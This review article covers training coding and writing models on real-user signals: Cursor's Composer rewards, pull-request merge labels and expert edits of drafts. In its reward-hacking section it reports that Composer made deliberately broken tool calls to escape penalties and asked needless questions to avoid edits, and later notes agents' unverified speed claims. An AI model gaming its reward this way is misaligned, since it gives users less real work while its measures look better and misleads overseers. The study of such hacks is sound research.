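Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing two versions among its users. Edits by the new version were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. If these are relative changes, and if 800 of every 1,000 edits stayed before, about 818 would stay now. The gains are small, and readers can't judge how precise they are without the number of users. The new version was also 10.3% faster, so some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may be due to shorter waits rather than better code.

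Persistence is still a better sign of quality than acceptance, because the developer has had time to run the code and change their mind. But an edit can also persist because the developer never read it or nobody has opened the file since. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit has to last. With a new version every five hours, the reward can hardly depend on whether code survives a week. Dissatisfied messages also miss some failures, since a user who gives up and fixes the bug by hand may not send one.

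### Two reward hacks

Cursor has disclosed two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer raised its measured reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail a task, because the example was then discarded and the failure went unpenalized.

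A example with hypothetical rewards shows why broken calls were advantageous. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time, attempting the task earns −0.6 on average. A broken call removes the example from the data, which is in effect a reward of 0 and so better than attempting the task. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, attempting the task becomes the better choice.

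In the second, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it hadn't written. Some questions are welcome, since a request may be ambiguous and an agent that edits too eagerly is a nuisance. But the reward function kept rewarding questions however many Composer asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the behaviour stabilised. It has not published the new formula.

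The Tab reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but it favors making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance rises above 25%. Suggesting nothing is also often right for Tab, because the developer hasn't asked for anything. But someone who asks an agent to fix a bug wants an edit, and a needless question wastes their time even if it doesn't break any code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people trying to finish their work notice when something is wrong. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

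But the reward may not capture what users want. Both hacks developed while Composer was working with real users, whose annoyance did not lower the reward enough to prevent them. Cursor caught the second one because it was separately tracking the share of responses with edits. Hacks that users don't notice would be harder to find. If Composer learned to write code that looks finished and discourages close reading, its edits might persist longer and complaints might fall, which would improve both of the published measures.

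The published results for Tab and Composer come from Cursor itself. Composer 2 has scores on public benchmarks, including 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real programming issues in several languages. These scores don't show whether training on live users helped, because the technical report attributes the improvement to further pretraining and to reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. A convincing outside check would give developers versions with and without the live training, in random order, and have other programmers review the resulting code without knowing which version was used.

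Users now usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Cursor expects agents to work alone for longer, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished piece of work, as a maintainer does when deciding whether to merge a pull request.

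## Merged and rejected pull requests from coding agents

A maintainer who merges or closes a pull request judges a complete change to the software, whereas a user of Cursor's Tab judges a line or two. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) counts 930,292 pull requests from five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in AIDev, a public dataset drawn from GitHub. Most of the studies below use some version of AIDev, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among studies of separate samples. Much of the data dates from the first seven months of 2025, and today's agents are considerably better.

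### From submission to label

A person or agent opens a pull request by changing some of a project's files and submitting the patch (the difference between the old and new versions) with a title and a description. Many projects then automatically build the software and run its tests. Reviewers may comment or ask for changes, and every revision starts the review again, as *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) describes. Someone eventually merges the patch into the main version or closes the request. The submitter can improve a closed request and resubmit it, according to *Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019), so nearly the same code can be labeled rejected in one request and merged in another.

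The simplest label is 1 for a merged pull request and 0 for one closed without merging. A merged request and a rejected one don't usually form a preference pair, because they solve different problems. The labels can also be unbalanced. Spangher and colleagues labelled about 141,000 pull requests, of which projects had merged 86%, so a model that always predicted a merge would be right 86% of the time. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) therefore also uses the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random merged request above a random rejected one. A model that always predicts a merge has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

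A real pair consists of the first version of a pull request and the version the project merged. Both address the same task, and the reviewers' objections often explain the difference. In one example from *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), the first version switched off some code on 32-bit iOS but not on Linux or Windows, and the merged version switched it off on all three. A language model that saw only the two versions and the original request wrote a review comment about the missing systems, which a human reviewer had also raised. *Themis* (2026), a family of reward models for code, uses similar before-and-after pairs from individual commits. These commits each change a single file for a single purpose, so that each pair will concern one criterion. Pairs from long reviews are harder to interpret, because the author may also have added a feature or adapted the code to other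 people's changes.

### A reward for resembling the merged patch

A merged patch can also serve as a reference answer. For *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected GitHub's public record from 2015 to August 2024. They kept only merged pull requests and removed bots' requests and trivial changes, which left about 11 million. For training, they selected requests that fixed a reported bug. Their model, a Llama with 70 billion parameters, reads the bug report and the relevant files, then writes its own patch.

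A patch in the wrong format receives a reward of −1. Any other patch receives a reward between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the merged patch. A standard Python function calculates this similarity as twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. The model writes 16 patches for each bug, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable.

The reward measures how closely a patch resembles the merged one, not whether it is correct. Suppose the merged patch is the line "if count > 0:", where count is a whole number. The line "if count < 0:" reverses the comparison but differs in only one of 13 characters, so it scores 24/26, or 0.92. The line "if count >= 1:" is equivalent to the merged line but scores 24/27, or 0.89. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage equivalent solutions. Rewarding only exact copies worked worse,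 because the model rarely produced one and the average reward stayed near zero.

The trained model solved 41.0% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a strong result for its size in February 2025. It wrote 500 patches per issue and used tests it had also written to help choose one. With 20 patches per issue, it solved 33.6%.

In a simpler test, the model received the files that needed changing and had one attempt at each issue. It solved 34.8% of the issues, compared with 5.4% before training. But only 12.2% of the original model's patches were in the right format, compared with 95.6% of the trained model's. Of the correctly formatted patches, 44% of the original model's and 36% of the trained model's solved the issue, although the original may have got the format right mainly on easier issues. A version trained on worked examples derived from the same pull requests is a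 fairer comparison. It got the format right about as often and solved 29.6%, or 26 fewer issues than the model trained with the similarity reward.

SWE-RL learns nothing from closed requests, so it doesn't have to interpret them. Anyone who trains a reward model on both outcomes does.

### How often a rejection means bad code

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents, all in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). They excluded 1,249 that had no human comments, sampled 353 rejected and 364 merged requests from the remaining 9,799, and read the discussion, test results and revisions of each. Their percentages refer to these two samples, not to all 11,048 requests.

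Of the 353 rejections, 126 followed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 had to do with workflow: someone had already fixed the problem, the request had gone inactive, or it had only been a test. For the remaining 117, the researchers could find no reason. If a developer reads every rejection as "bad code", the share of correct labels is therefore at least

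$$\frac{126}{353} = 35.7\%$$

and, if every unexplained rejection was also a failure, at most

$$\frac{126 + 117}{353} = 68.8\%$$

Dropping the unexplained cases from the training data would not help much, since only 126 of the other 236 rejections, or 53%, were failures.

Across all closed requests, the share of rejections that were about the code has a wider range, 30 to 74%. This estimate scales the sample up to the 3,620 rejections it came from, which have nearly the same mix of agents, and adds the 654 rejected requests that the researchers had set aside, counting those as unexplained. The share also depends on the agent. It is between 48 and 83% for Codex but between 24 and 55% for Devin, many of whose requests ended for workflow reasons. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to penalize Devin's style partly for reasons unrelated to its code.

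Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found even fewer explanations. They read 109 rejected requests from each of the five agents and 109 from humans, and looked for reasons only in the discussions. They found no explanation for 69.0% of the agents' requests and 62.4% of the humans'. The agents' share is about twice what Peralta and colleagues found, probably because Peralta's team excluded requests without human comments and counted failed tests as a reason. Reviewers gave bugs, poor design, needless complexity or lack of value as the main reason in only 18 of the 545 agent rejections, or 3.3%. Almost a third of Devin's rejected requests had gone inactive, and Devin can close inactive requests automatically. A few people had submitted requests only to see what an agent would do.

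Nakashima and colleagues suggest filtering out pull requests that their own author closed within a week. These often lack an explanation. The filter is only moderately accurate, and it doesn't remove duplicates and other workflow cases that do have an explanation.

Rejections can still reveal problems that tests miss. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) read 60 pull requests from coding agents, 30 merged and 30 rejected. The main reason for rejection was disagreement over design in 10 cases, an incomplete solution in 7, and incorrect code or failed checks in only 2. They picked some of the cases deliberately, so these proportions don't describe agent requests in general. A developer would want a maintainer's design objections, since a program can already detect failed tests, but the label 0 doesn't distinguish between these two reasons for rejection.

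### The same code in a different repository

Suppose one repository merges 95% of pull requests and another merges 40%, whichever agent they come from. Agent P sends 900 requests to the first and 100 to the second, and agent Q does the reverse. P's overall merge rate will be 89.5% and Q's will be 45.5%, although their code is equally good. Even if Q's merge rate were three points higher than P's in each repository, its overall rate would be only 48.5%.

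Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, correct for this with a mixed model. It estimates the probability of a merge from the agent, the period and a separate baseline for each repository, known as a random intercept:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{merged}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{agent} + \beta_{period} + u_{repository}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and u is positive for repositories that merge more than most. Setting u to its average gives each agent's estimated merge rate in a typical repository. The table compares these estimates with raw rates calculated from the study's counts, for popular Python projects with at least two pull requests from the agent.

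| Agent | Pull requests | Raw merge rate | Estimate for a typical repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 191 | 79% | 84.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 5,954 | 91% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 521 | 55% | 63.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,218 | 70% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 38% | 43.0% |

Codex leads Claude Code by 12 points in the raw figures but trails it by 11 in the estimates. The most likely explanation is that many of Codex's requests went to repositories that merge nearly everything. The 11-point gap isn't statistically significant, partly because Claude Code's requests came from only 22 repositories, so the data don't establish that either agent is better. The model also doesn't account for the task or who submitted the request.

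Russo measured how much rejection depends on the repository, using 280 repositories that had received pull requests from both agents and humans. After he adjusted for the size of the change and some features of the project, differences between repositories accounted for 27% of the variation in rejection for agents and 13% for humans. This implies that a repository one standard deviation stricter than average multiplies the odds of rejection by about 3 for an agent and 2 for a human. If an average repository rejected 20% of pull requests from each group, the stricter one would reject about 43% of those from agents and 33% of those from humans.

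A repository's past decisions can predict a merge better than the change itself does. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 pull requests in which coding agents claimed to make software faster. The merge rate was 33% in repositories that had merged a low share of earlier ag

requests and 84% in those that had merged a high share. It also rose with the same agent's track record in the repository, from between 31 and 37% to 70%. The type of problem, the tests and the measurements made no detectable difference. However, deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes, compared with 15% in rejected ones, and this difference held within agents and within repositories.

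Comparing merged and closed requests from the same repository would control for that repository's usual merge rate, but it would also discard much of the data. In Spangher and colleagues' collection, 71% of requests came from repositories that merge at least 85% of their requests, and only about 15% came from repositories that merge between 30% and 70%.

The task would still differ between two such requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects merged most changes to dependencies, licences and build scripts, often more than 90%, but merged new functions and connections to language models less readily. A reward model could therefore learn to score a version update above a new feature. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) gives an example of how such factors combine. Crediting a co-author seemed to be related to whether projects merged an agent's request. But Codex, which supplied 64.9%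 of the requests and had a high merge rate, rarely credited a co-author, while Copilot and Devin usually did. Once the researchers controlled for the repository and the structure of the request, no clear effect remained for any agent.

### Who submits the change

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used 64 features to predict which of 40,214 human and agent pull requests were merged. Features of the submitter, such as earlier reviews and number of followers, accounted for 69% of the model's explanatory power for human requests and 76% for agent requests. The description of the change accounted for less than 1% in both cases.

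The strongest predictor of a merge was whether the submitter also merged the request, which multiplied the odds by 219 for humans and 5,419 for agents. These figures are too large to take literally, because the researchers counted requests that were still open as not merged. Nobody can have merged an open request, so this feature partly reveals the outcome. A more useful comparison is that the submitter merged 77.5% of the agents' merged requests and 57.6% of the humans'. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit requests through the account of the developer who started them, so many of these developers were approving work they had asked for.

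Who submitted a pull request mattered before coding agents existed. Qi and colleagues cite Tsay and colleagues' 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, in which earlier contact with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of a merge more than including tests did. They also cite Wyrich and colleagues, who found in 2021 that projects merged 37% of bots' requests and 73% of humans'. Prejudice need not explain either result, since a regular contributor knows what the project wants, and bots often propose routine updates that a newer update soon replaces.

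*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey that comes closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the code. Reviewers rated how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed the automated checks, without further explanation, if it came from a human or from an AI. They were less willing to accept the AI's change, even for routine work, and the gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Experienced reviewers were as reluctant as others. The survey measures stated intentions rather than actual merges, and reviewers may have good reason to expect hidden faults in AI-written code. But if reviewers act as they answered, identical code would get different labels depending on who wrote it.

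A contributor's gender may also affect whether a pull request is merged. *The Effects of Gender Signals and Performance in Online Product Reviews* mentions an analysis of GitHub, based on self-reported gender, which suggests that projects accept women's contributions more often than men's. We can't tell from this overall difference how reviewers react to a woman's name, because women and men may differ in experience or in the projects they choose, and many accounts don't indicate a gender. A better test would compare similar changes by newcomers whose profiles reveal their gender and newcomers whose profiles don't.

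### What a merge establishes

A merge usually means that someone responsible for the code was willing to include it in the project. That person may have to maintain the change for years, an obligation that an upvote doesn't create. However, some projects let a bot merge requests that meet set conditions.

Developers may merge an agent's request without reading the code closely. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent requests were merged within six minutes. Within the same repositories, 9.6% of agent requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. A developer who watched the agent work may have checked the code beforehand, but GitHub has no record of it. The label's meaning may also be changing. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge an agent's request rose from about 20 minutes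 in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. Possible reasons include more careful review and longer queues.

Nachuma and Zibran found that receiving at least one review was the strongest predictor that an agent's pull request would be merged, perhaps because reviewers spend time only on changes they think are worth saving. Large changes were less likely to be merged, as were those whose author rewrote the commit history during review. Adding tests or making more revisions had no clear effect. In Yoshioka and colleagues' data, each additional comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for humans but lowered them by 2.8% for agents, possibly because long discussions of an agent's work are more often about mistakes.

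The merged code isn't always the agent's own first attempt, either. Of the 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues read, the agent revised 28 after reviewers' feedback, and reviewers added their own changes to another 28. Together these make up 15.4%. Another 79.1% were merged without visible corrections, and the rest were unclear. Most of the corrections concerned missing tests, the setup of automated checks or the project's conventions. Training on the merged version of a corrected request as if the agent had written it alone would credit the agent with the reviewers' work, while training on the first version would label code as good even though reviewers had wanted it changed.

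Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, use a finer label to deal with this. They measure the share of lines written by OpenHands, a coding agent, that remain in the merged version. If the agent writes 100 lines, the user asks for a redesign, and the agent replaces 80 of those lines with 60 new ones before the merge, the merge labels both rounds of work as successes. The share of surviving lines is 0.2 for the first round and 1 for the second. Models trained on this share separated successes from failures better than those trained on merges, although only 4% of the rounds had the finer label and 6% had a merge label. Surviving lines may also just be easier to predict. Models trained only on benchmark tests did no better than chance on these real-world outcomes, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.48.

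Qi and colleagues checked whether merged code did what its author claimed. In one example, Devin reported that a change to a scheduling program had cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer asked for a stricter speed test, another approved the change, and the project merged it after 1.1 hours. Nobody reported repeating the measurement. When the researchers ran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 had no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that its tests didn't cover. Of the 23 rejected fixes they could run, 6 did what their authors had claimed.

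If someone paired a random merged fix with a random rejected one, these results suggest that only the merged fix would work in roughly 44% of pairs (0.60 × 0.74) and only the rejected one in 10% (0.40 × 0.26). In the rest, both or neither would work. So when just one of the two works, it would be the merged fix about four times out of five. The true figure could be quite different, because the samples are small and the researchers tested the rejected fixes in a short pilot, mostly on workloads that an agent had built. The estimate also covers only speed, which the researchers could measure without asking a maintainer.

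## Edits of model drafts by writers and other professionals

When someone edits a language model's draft, the draft and the edited version form a pair, much like the first and merged versions of a pull request. Writers, doctors and office workers now edit model-written text at work, so the applications they use could collect many of these pairs.

### One edit, three uses

An edit leaves a prompt, a draft and a revision. Developers can train a model to imitate the revision, treat the two versions as a preference pair, or treat the amount of editing as a cost to reduce. As an example, a prompt asks for a few lines about a man at a bus stop, and the model writes:

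> The rain fell steadily. Tom waited for the bus, his heart heavy with unspoken regret.

An editor changes this to:

> The rain fell steadily. Tom waited for the bus. He had missed two already.

Imitation trains the model to predict the revision word by word, as Tencent does with the code that developers leave in place. Nine of the revision's 14 words come from the model's own draft, and the model likely gave them a high probability already, so it learns mostly from the last five. This training doesn't use the draft, so the model gets no direct signal that the phrase about Tom's heart was a mistake.

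To use the two versions as a preference pair, a developer could train a reward model, as LitBench does with stories. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, apply it to edits. For a prompt x, a draft y and a revision y′, the loss is

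$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives a text, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The loss has the same form as a reward model's, but a text's score is β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, the factor by which the text's probability has changed since training began. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy.

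In the example, both versions begin with the same nine words, whose probabilities cancel, so the loss depends only on the two endings. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives the loss in this form for a single edited passage and points out that DPO explicitly pushes the model away from the original passage, while imitation only pulls it towards the correction. If the edit came in the middle of a text, the probabilities of the unchanged words after it would not cancel exactly, because they depend on the words before them.

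Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the new ending becomes four times as probable and the old one half as probable, the difference between the logarithms is log 8, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.59. But the loss would be the same if the new ending became half as probable and the old one a sixteenth as probable. The model would then be more likely to write something no editor has seen. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues in which both texts became less probable.

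An edit is usually measured by its edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version. Here the editor substituted five words and deleted one, so the distance is 6, or 0.4 as a share of the draft's 15 words. A developer can train a second model to predict this distance for any draft, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write drafts with a low predicted distance. Edit distance is a crude measure of how bad a draft was, though. Inserting the word "not" into a contract adds only 1 to the distance, even if it reverses the meaning of a clause, while cutting a harmless sentence of 20 words adds 20.

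Edits have a clear advantage over votes as a source of pairs because an edited draft is, almost by definition, close to the original. Two stories for the same r/WritingPrompts prompt may have hardly a sentence in common, so it is hard for a model to learn which differences mattered. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality that is high when two texts have many of the desired differences but are otherwise similar. A good edit should score well on this measure.

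### LAMP: paragraphs edited by professional writers

*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) presents LAMP, a corpus of 1,057 model-written paragraphs with 8,035 edits by 18 writers who had formal training in creative writing. GPT-4o turned published paragraphs into writing prompts. About 80% of the published paragraphs were literary fiction from The New Yorker, and the rest were travel and food writing, personal essays and advice. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each responded to about a third of the prompts, and the writers edited the responses.

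The researchers paid the writers $100 to edit each batch of 25 paragraphs, taught them seven categories of fault and encouraged them to improve the text as they saw fit. LAMP therefore shows what experts change when they take the time to edit, but not how often or how carefully people edit drafts for their own use, or how much those edits would cost to collect and clean.

The categories came from an earlier round, in which eight writers described faults in their own words and the researchers merged their 50 labels into seven. In LAMP, awkward word choice accounts for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The other three categories are purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense. The three models' drafts had similar faults in similar proportions, and the writers' ratings of them did not differ significantly.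 All three models date from 2024, so the proportions may differ for current models.

Replacements made up 74% of the writers' edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. The researchers counted an edit as a deletion if it only removed text or shortened it by at least 40 characters (roughly ten words), and as an insertion if it only added text or lengthened it by at least that much. Many replacements will therefore also have shortened the text a little.

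Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs to test how much the edits depend on the editor. They averaged 9.4, 6.3 and 6.0 edits per paragraph. The overlap between the passages they edited was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when the category of edit also had to match. In one paragraph, all three objected to a comparison of some numbers to "an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and rewrote it in different ways, while the third called it unnecessary exposition and deleted it. Experts seem to agree more about where a text goes wrong than about why, so the shares of the seven categories are only approximate.

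### Is the revision really better?

Treating an edit as a preference pair assumes that the revision is better than the draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this by asking 12 of the writers to rank three versions of 200 paragraphs: the model's draft, another writer's revision, and a language model's automatic edit. Three writers judged each paragraph. The writers' revisions had an average rank of 1.5, the automatic edits 2.0 and the drafts 2.5.

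Despite these averages, judges sometimes preferred the draft to the revision. The revision came first in 65% of the rankings, and its average rank implies that it came last in about 15%. The draft came last in 60%, and therefore first in about 9%. A judge prefers the draft to the revision only when the draft comes first or the revision comes last. These cases may overlap, so the draft beat the revision in between 15 and 24% of the rankings. If a developer labelled every revision as chosen, another expert would disagree with about one label in five.

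Real users may produce more wrong labels than this, because they take less care than writers hired to improve a paragraph. Ordinary readers might also disagree with the revisions more often than the judges did, because the judges had worked with the same list of faults as the editors. Readers who haven't spent weeks removing clichés may mind them less.

To produce the automatic edits, a language model first picked out faulty passages, then rewrote each one using 25 examples of writers' edits in the same category. About 65% of its edits were replacements, 25% deletions and 10% insertions, similar to the writers' mix. The results were equally good when the writers had picked the passages, so rewriting seems to be the harder step. The model was good at simplifying purple prose but bad at adding detail. Given a vague description of a man in a city, it compared his eyes to a deep well and his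 face to a map of the city's corruption. An editor's examples can't supply the detail that a different story needs, though they can show that it is missing.

### Training a reward model on edits

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu turned LAMP into training data for reward models. The corpus has 1,282 pairs in this paper, and they used 1,000 for training. Each pair produces two comparisons, one for each order of the texts, so that the model can't rely on position. It also produces two scores, because the writers had rated every paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. One writer's median rating for the drafts was 7 and another's was 2, so the researchers first put the ratings on a common scale. The writers may still have rated their own revisions generously.

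The best reward model agreed with 74% of 4,729 judgments from five datasets. General language models did little better than guessing on the same judgments, and did especially badly when one text was by a human. In one example, a model rated its own paragraph above one by Annie Ernaux, the Nobel laureate in literature. About a quarter of the judgments came from LAMP's own test set, where the edits are by the same group of writers, so the other datasets are a stronger test of whether the reward model generalizes.

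However, in every LAMP pair, only the chosen text contains any human writing. A reward model could therefore do well on similar pairs by recognising human prose without judging its quality. A further test, in which language models wrote all the texts, partly rules this out. The researchers trained a model to edit its own drafts, generated several revisions of each, and ranked them with the reward model. Nine experienced writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores differed by more than one point.

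By comparison, the LitBench reward model matched crowd workers only 56.4% of the time on model-written stories. The gap suggests that a thousand careful edits can be as useful as a much larger number of votes for judging a model's prose. It doesn't show that edits are better labels than votes, because the studies used different texts and judges.

### How edits stay close to the draft

An editor who receives a dull scene will probably fix its sentences before asking whether the story needs the scene. The resulting pair can teach a model that the revised scene is better than the original, but not that a different opening would have been better than both. In LAMP, about 70% of the edits other than deletions kept the original meaning, according to an automatic similarity measure with a cut-off that the researchers chose by hand and call somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that editing single paragraphs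 misses problems with structure or theme that appear only in longer texts.

This anchoring on the draft limits what a model can learn from edits. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen texts, and that a model is unlikely to become much better than they are. If an edit only slightly improves a mediocre draft, the label may be right even though the chosen text is still poor. Every prompt in LAMP came from a published paragraph, so judges could have ranked that paragraph alongside the revision to show how large this problem is, but the study didn't include that comparison.

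Anchoring also makes edit distance a weak measure of quality. The writers in LAMP edited worse drafts more, but the correlation between a draft's rating and its edit distance was only −0.31, so differences in rating account for about a tenth of the variation in the amount of editing. The editor's habits must explain some of the rest, since one writer made about 50% more edits than the other two on the 50 paragraphs they shared. A model whose drafts went to that writer would seem worse. A hopeless draft can even have a low edit distance if the editor sees no point in fixing it.

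### Learning from edits in logs

Edits that people make to model drafts for their own use could serve as preference labels, but few companies release them, so researchers have mostly had to simulate the users. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), Gao, Taymanov and colleagues introduced PRELUDE, a framework for reducing how much a user edits over time. GPT-4 simulates the user, whose hidden preferences depend on the type of document, such as bullet points for summaries of Wikipedia pages and an informal tone for emails to friends.

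After each substantial edit, their method has the language model write a short description of a preference that would explain the edit. When a similar document comes up, the system adds this description to the prompt, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Over 200 rounds each of summarising documents and writing emails, this method led to less editing than any of the alternatives. The user can also read the description and correct it, which isn't possible with a change to the model's parameters. But the edits came from GPT-4, which was trying to satisfy a preference that the researchers had written down in a few words. A novelist's reasons for changing a sentence may be much harder to describe.

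Misra and colleagues used the same two tasks to study when to imitate revisions, when to train on pairs and when to use edit cost. Their analysis assumes that people edit texts towards what they want more often than away from it, in proportion to how strongly they prefer the result. It also assumes that an editor has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the best response. One round of editing then leaves at most 1 − γ of the original distance between the model's behaviour and the ideal.

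If γ is 0.8, the revisions are at most 20% as far from the ideal as the drafts, and imitation should work well. If γ is 0.1, up to 90% of the distance can remain, and collecting more edits will not remove it because the model learns to copy the revisions, including their remaining flaws. DPO avoids this limit because it needs only the direction of each improvement, but the pairs must cover the range of responses that the model might learn to write. Learning from edit cost can be the most efficient choice when γ is low and the pairs lack that coverage, provided that costs follow a simple pattern and the drafts already include some good responses.

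In the experiments, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts and a larger language model simulated the user. One version of the simulated user corrected everything that conflicted with the user's preferences, while the other corrected only some of it each time. In the final test, the simulated user corrected everything. The table gives the average edit distance for new drafts as a share of the draft's length, so lower is better.

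| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the analysis predicts, imitation worked less well with partial edits than with full edits, and partial edits of summaries barely helped it. DPO did better than imitation with partial edits, though on summaries the difference is within the variation between runs. With full edits of summaries, DPO was worse than no training. The models it produced tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before measuring the edits.

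Training on both losses together gave by far the best summaries, but with partial edits it barely improved the emails. The last method keeps all the trained models, tries each one and increasingly uses whichever produces drafts that need the least editing. It never had the best result, but it was within about 0.08 of it in every column. A developer who doesn't know how thoroughly users edit might reasonably choose this method. Misra and colleagues did not test training on edit cost, so their advice about when to use it is based only on theory.

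### Drafts that nobody edits

Many drafts in a real log will have no edits, either because the user approved of the draft or because they were in a hurry. Cursor's measure of whether code edits survive has the same ambiguity. Careful editors also leave questionable passages unchanged. In one LAMP paragraph, a writer kept a phrase about an "unsettling sense of mystery" that two others changed.

The three training methods treat an unedited draft differently. Imitation uses it as an example to copy. Edit cost gives it 0, the best possible score. In DPO, the draft and the revision are identical, so their scores cancel, the loss is always log 2, and the model learns nothing from the pair. DPO is therefore the safest choice if many users leave drafts unedited because they are in a hurry, but it also ignores the drafts that users read and liked.

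Edit cost can be far too low when users are in a hurry. If every draft needs edits with a cost of 0.3, but users send half of the drafts without reading them, the average cost will be 0.15 and the drafts will seem twice as good as they are. PRELUDE's method has a similar weakness. After a round with little or no editing, it stores the preference it used for that draft as the correct one, so a user who skips the editing would confirm a wrong guess.

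By contrast, when Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate users by editing drafts directly, it changed something every time, even if the draft already satisfied the preference. They had to add a first step in which GPT-4 decided whether any edit was necessary. An unedited draft therefore meant approval in their experiments, whereas a tired person may leave a draft unedited without approving of it.

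### Facts the model could not have known

Some edits are correct but still make bad training targets. A doctor may add a test result that arrived after the model wrote its draft, or something the patient said in the corridor. A model trained to imitate the revision without this information may learn to invent test results.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, looked for such edits in 30,000 patient encounters from a product that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. A language model flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit that the drafting model's input didn't support. One researcher checked a sample of 20 and found 80% of the flags correct, which gives an estimate of about 46% of notes (0.57 × 0.80). Because the sample was so small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half. The estimate also doesn't account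 for notes that the language model failed to flag.

They couldn't release these notes, so they built a training set from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of a clinician's summary of the same stay. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and found them all reasonable.

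Training the models to imitate the edited summaries made their output cover more of what clinicians had written, but also made it less faithful to the records. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a measure of overlap in medical terms rose from 0.253 to 0.380, while an accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a 1-to-5 scale. The other two models changed in the same directions. A developer who compared the new summaries only with the clinicians' would have seen an improvement.

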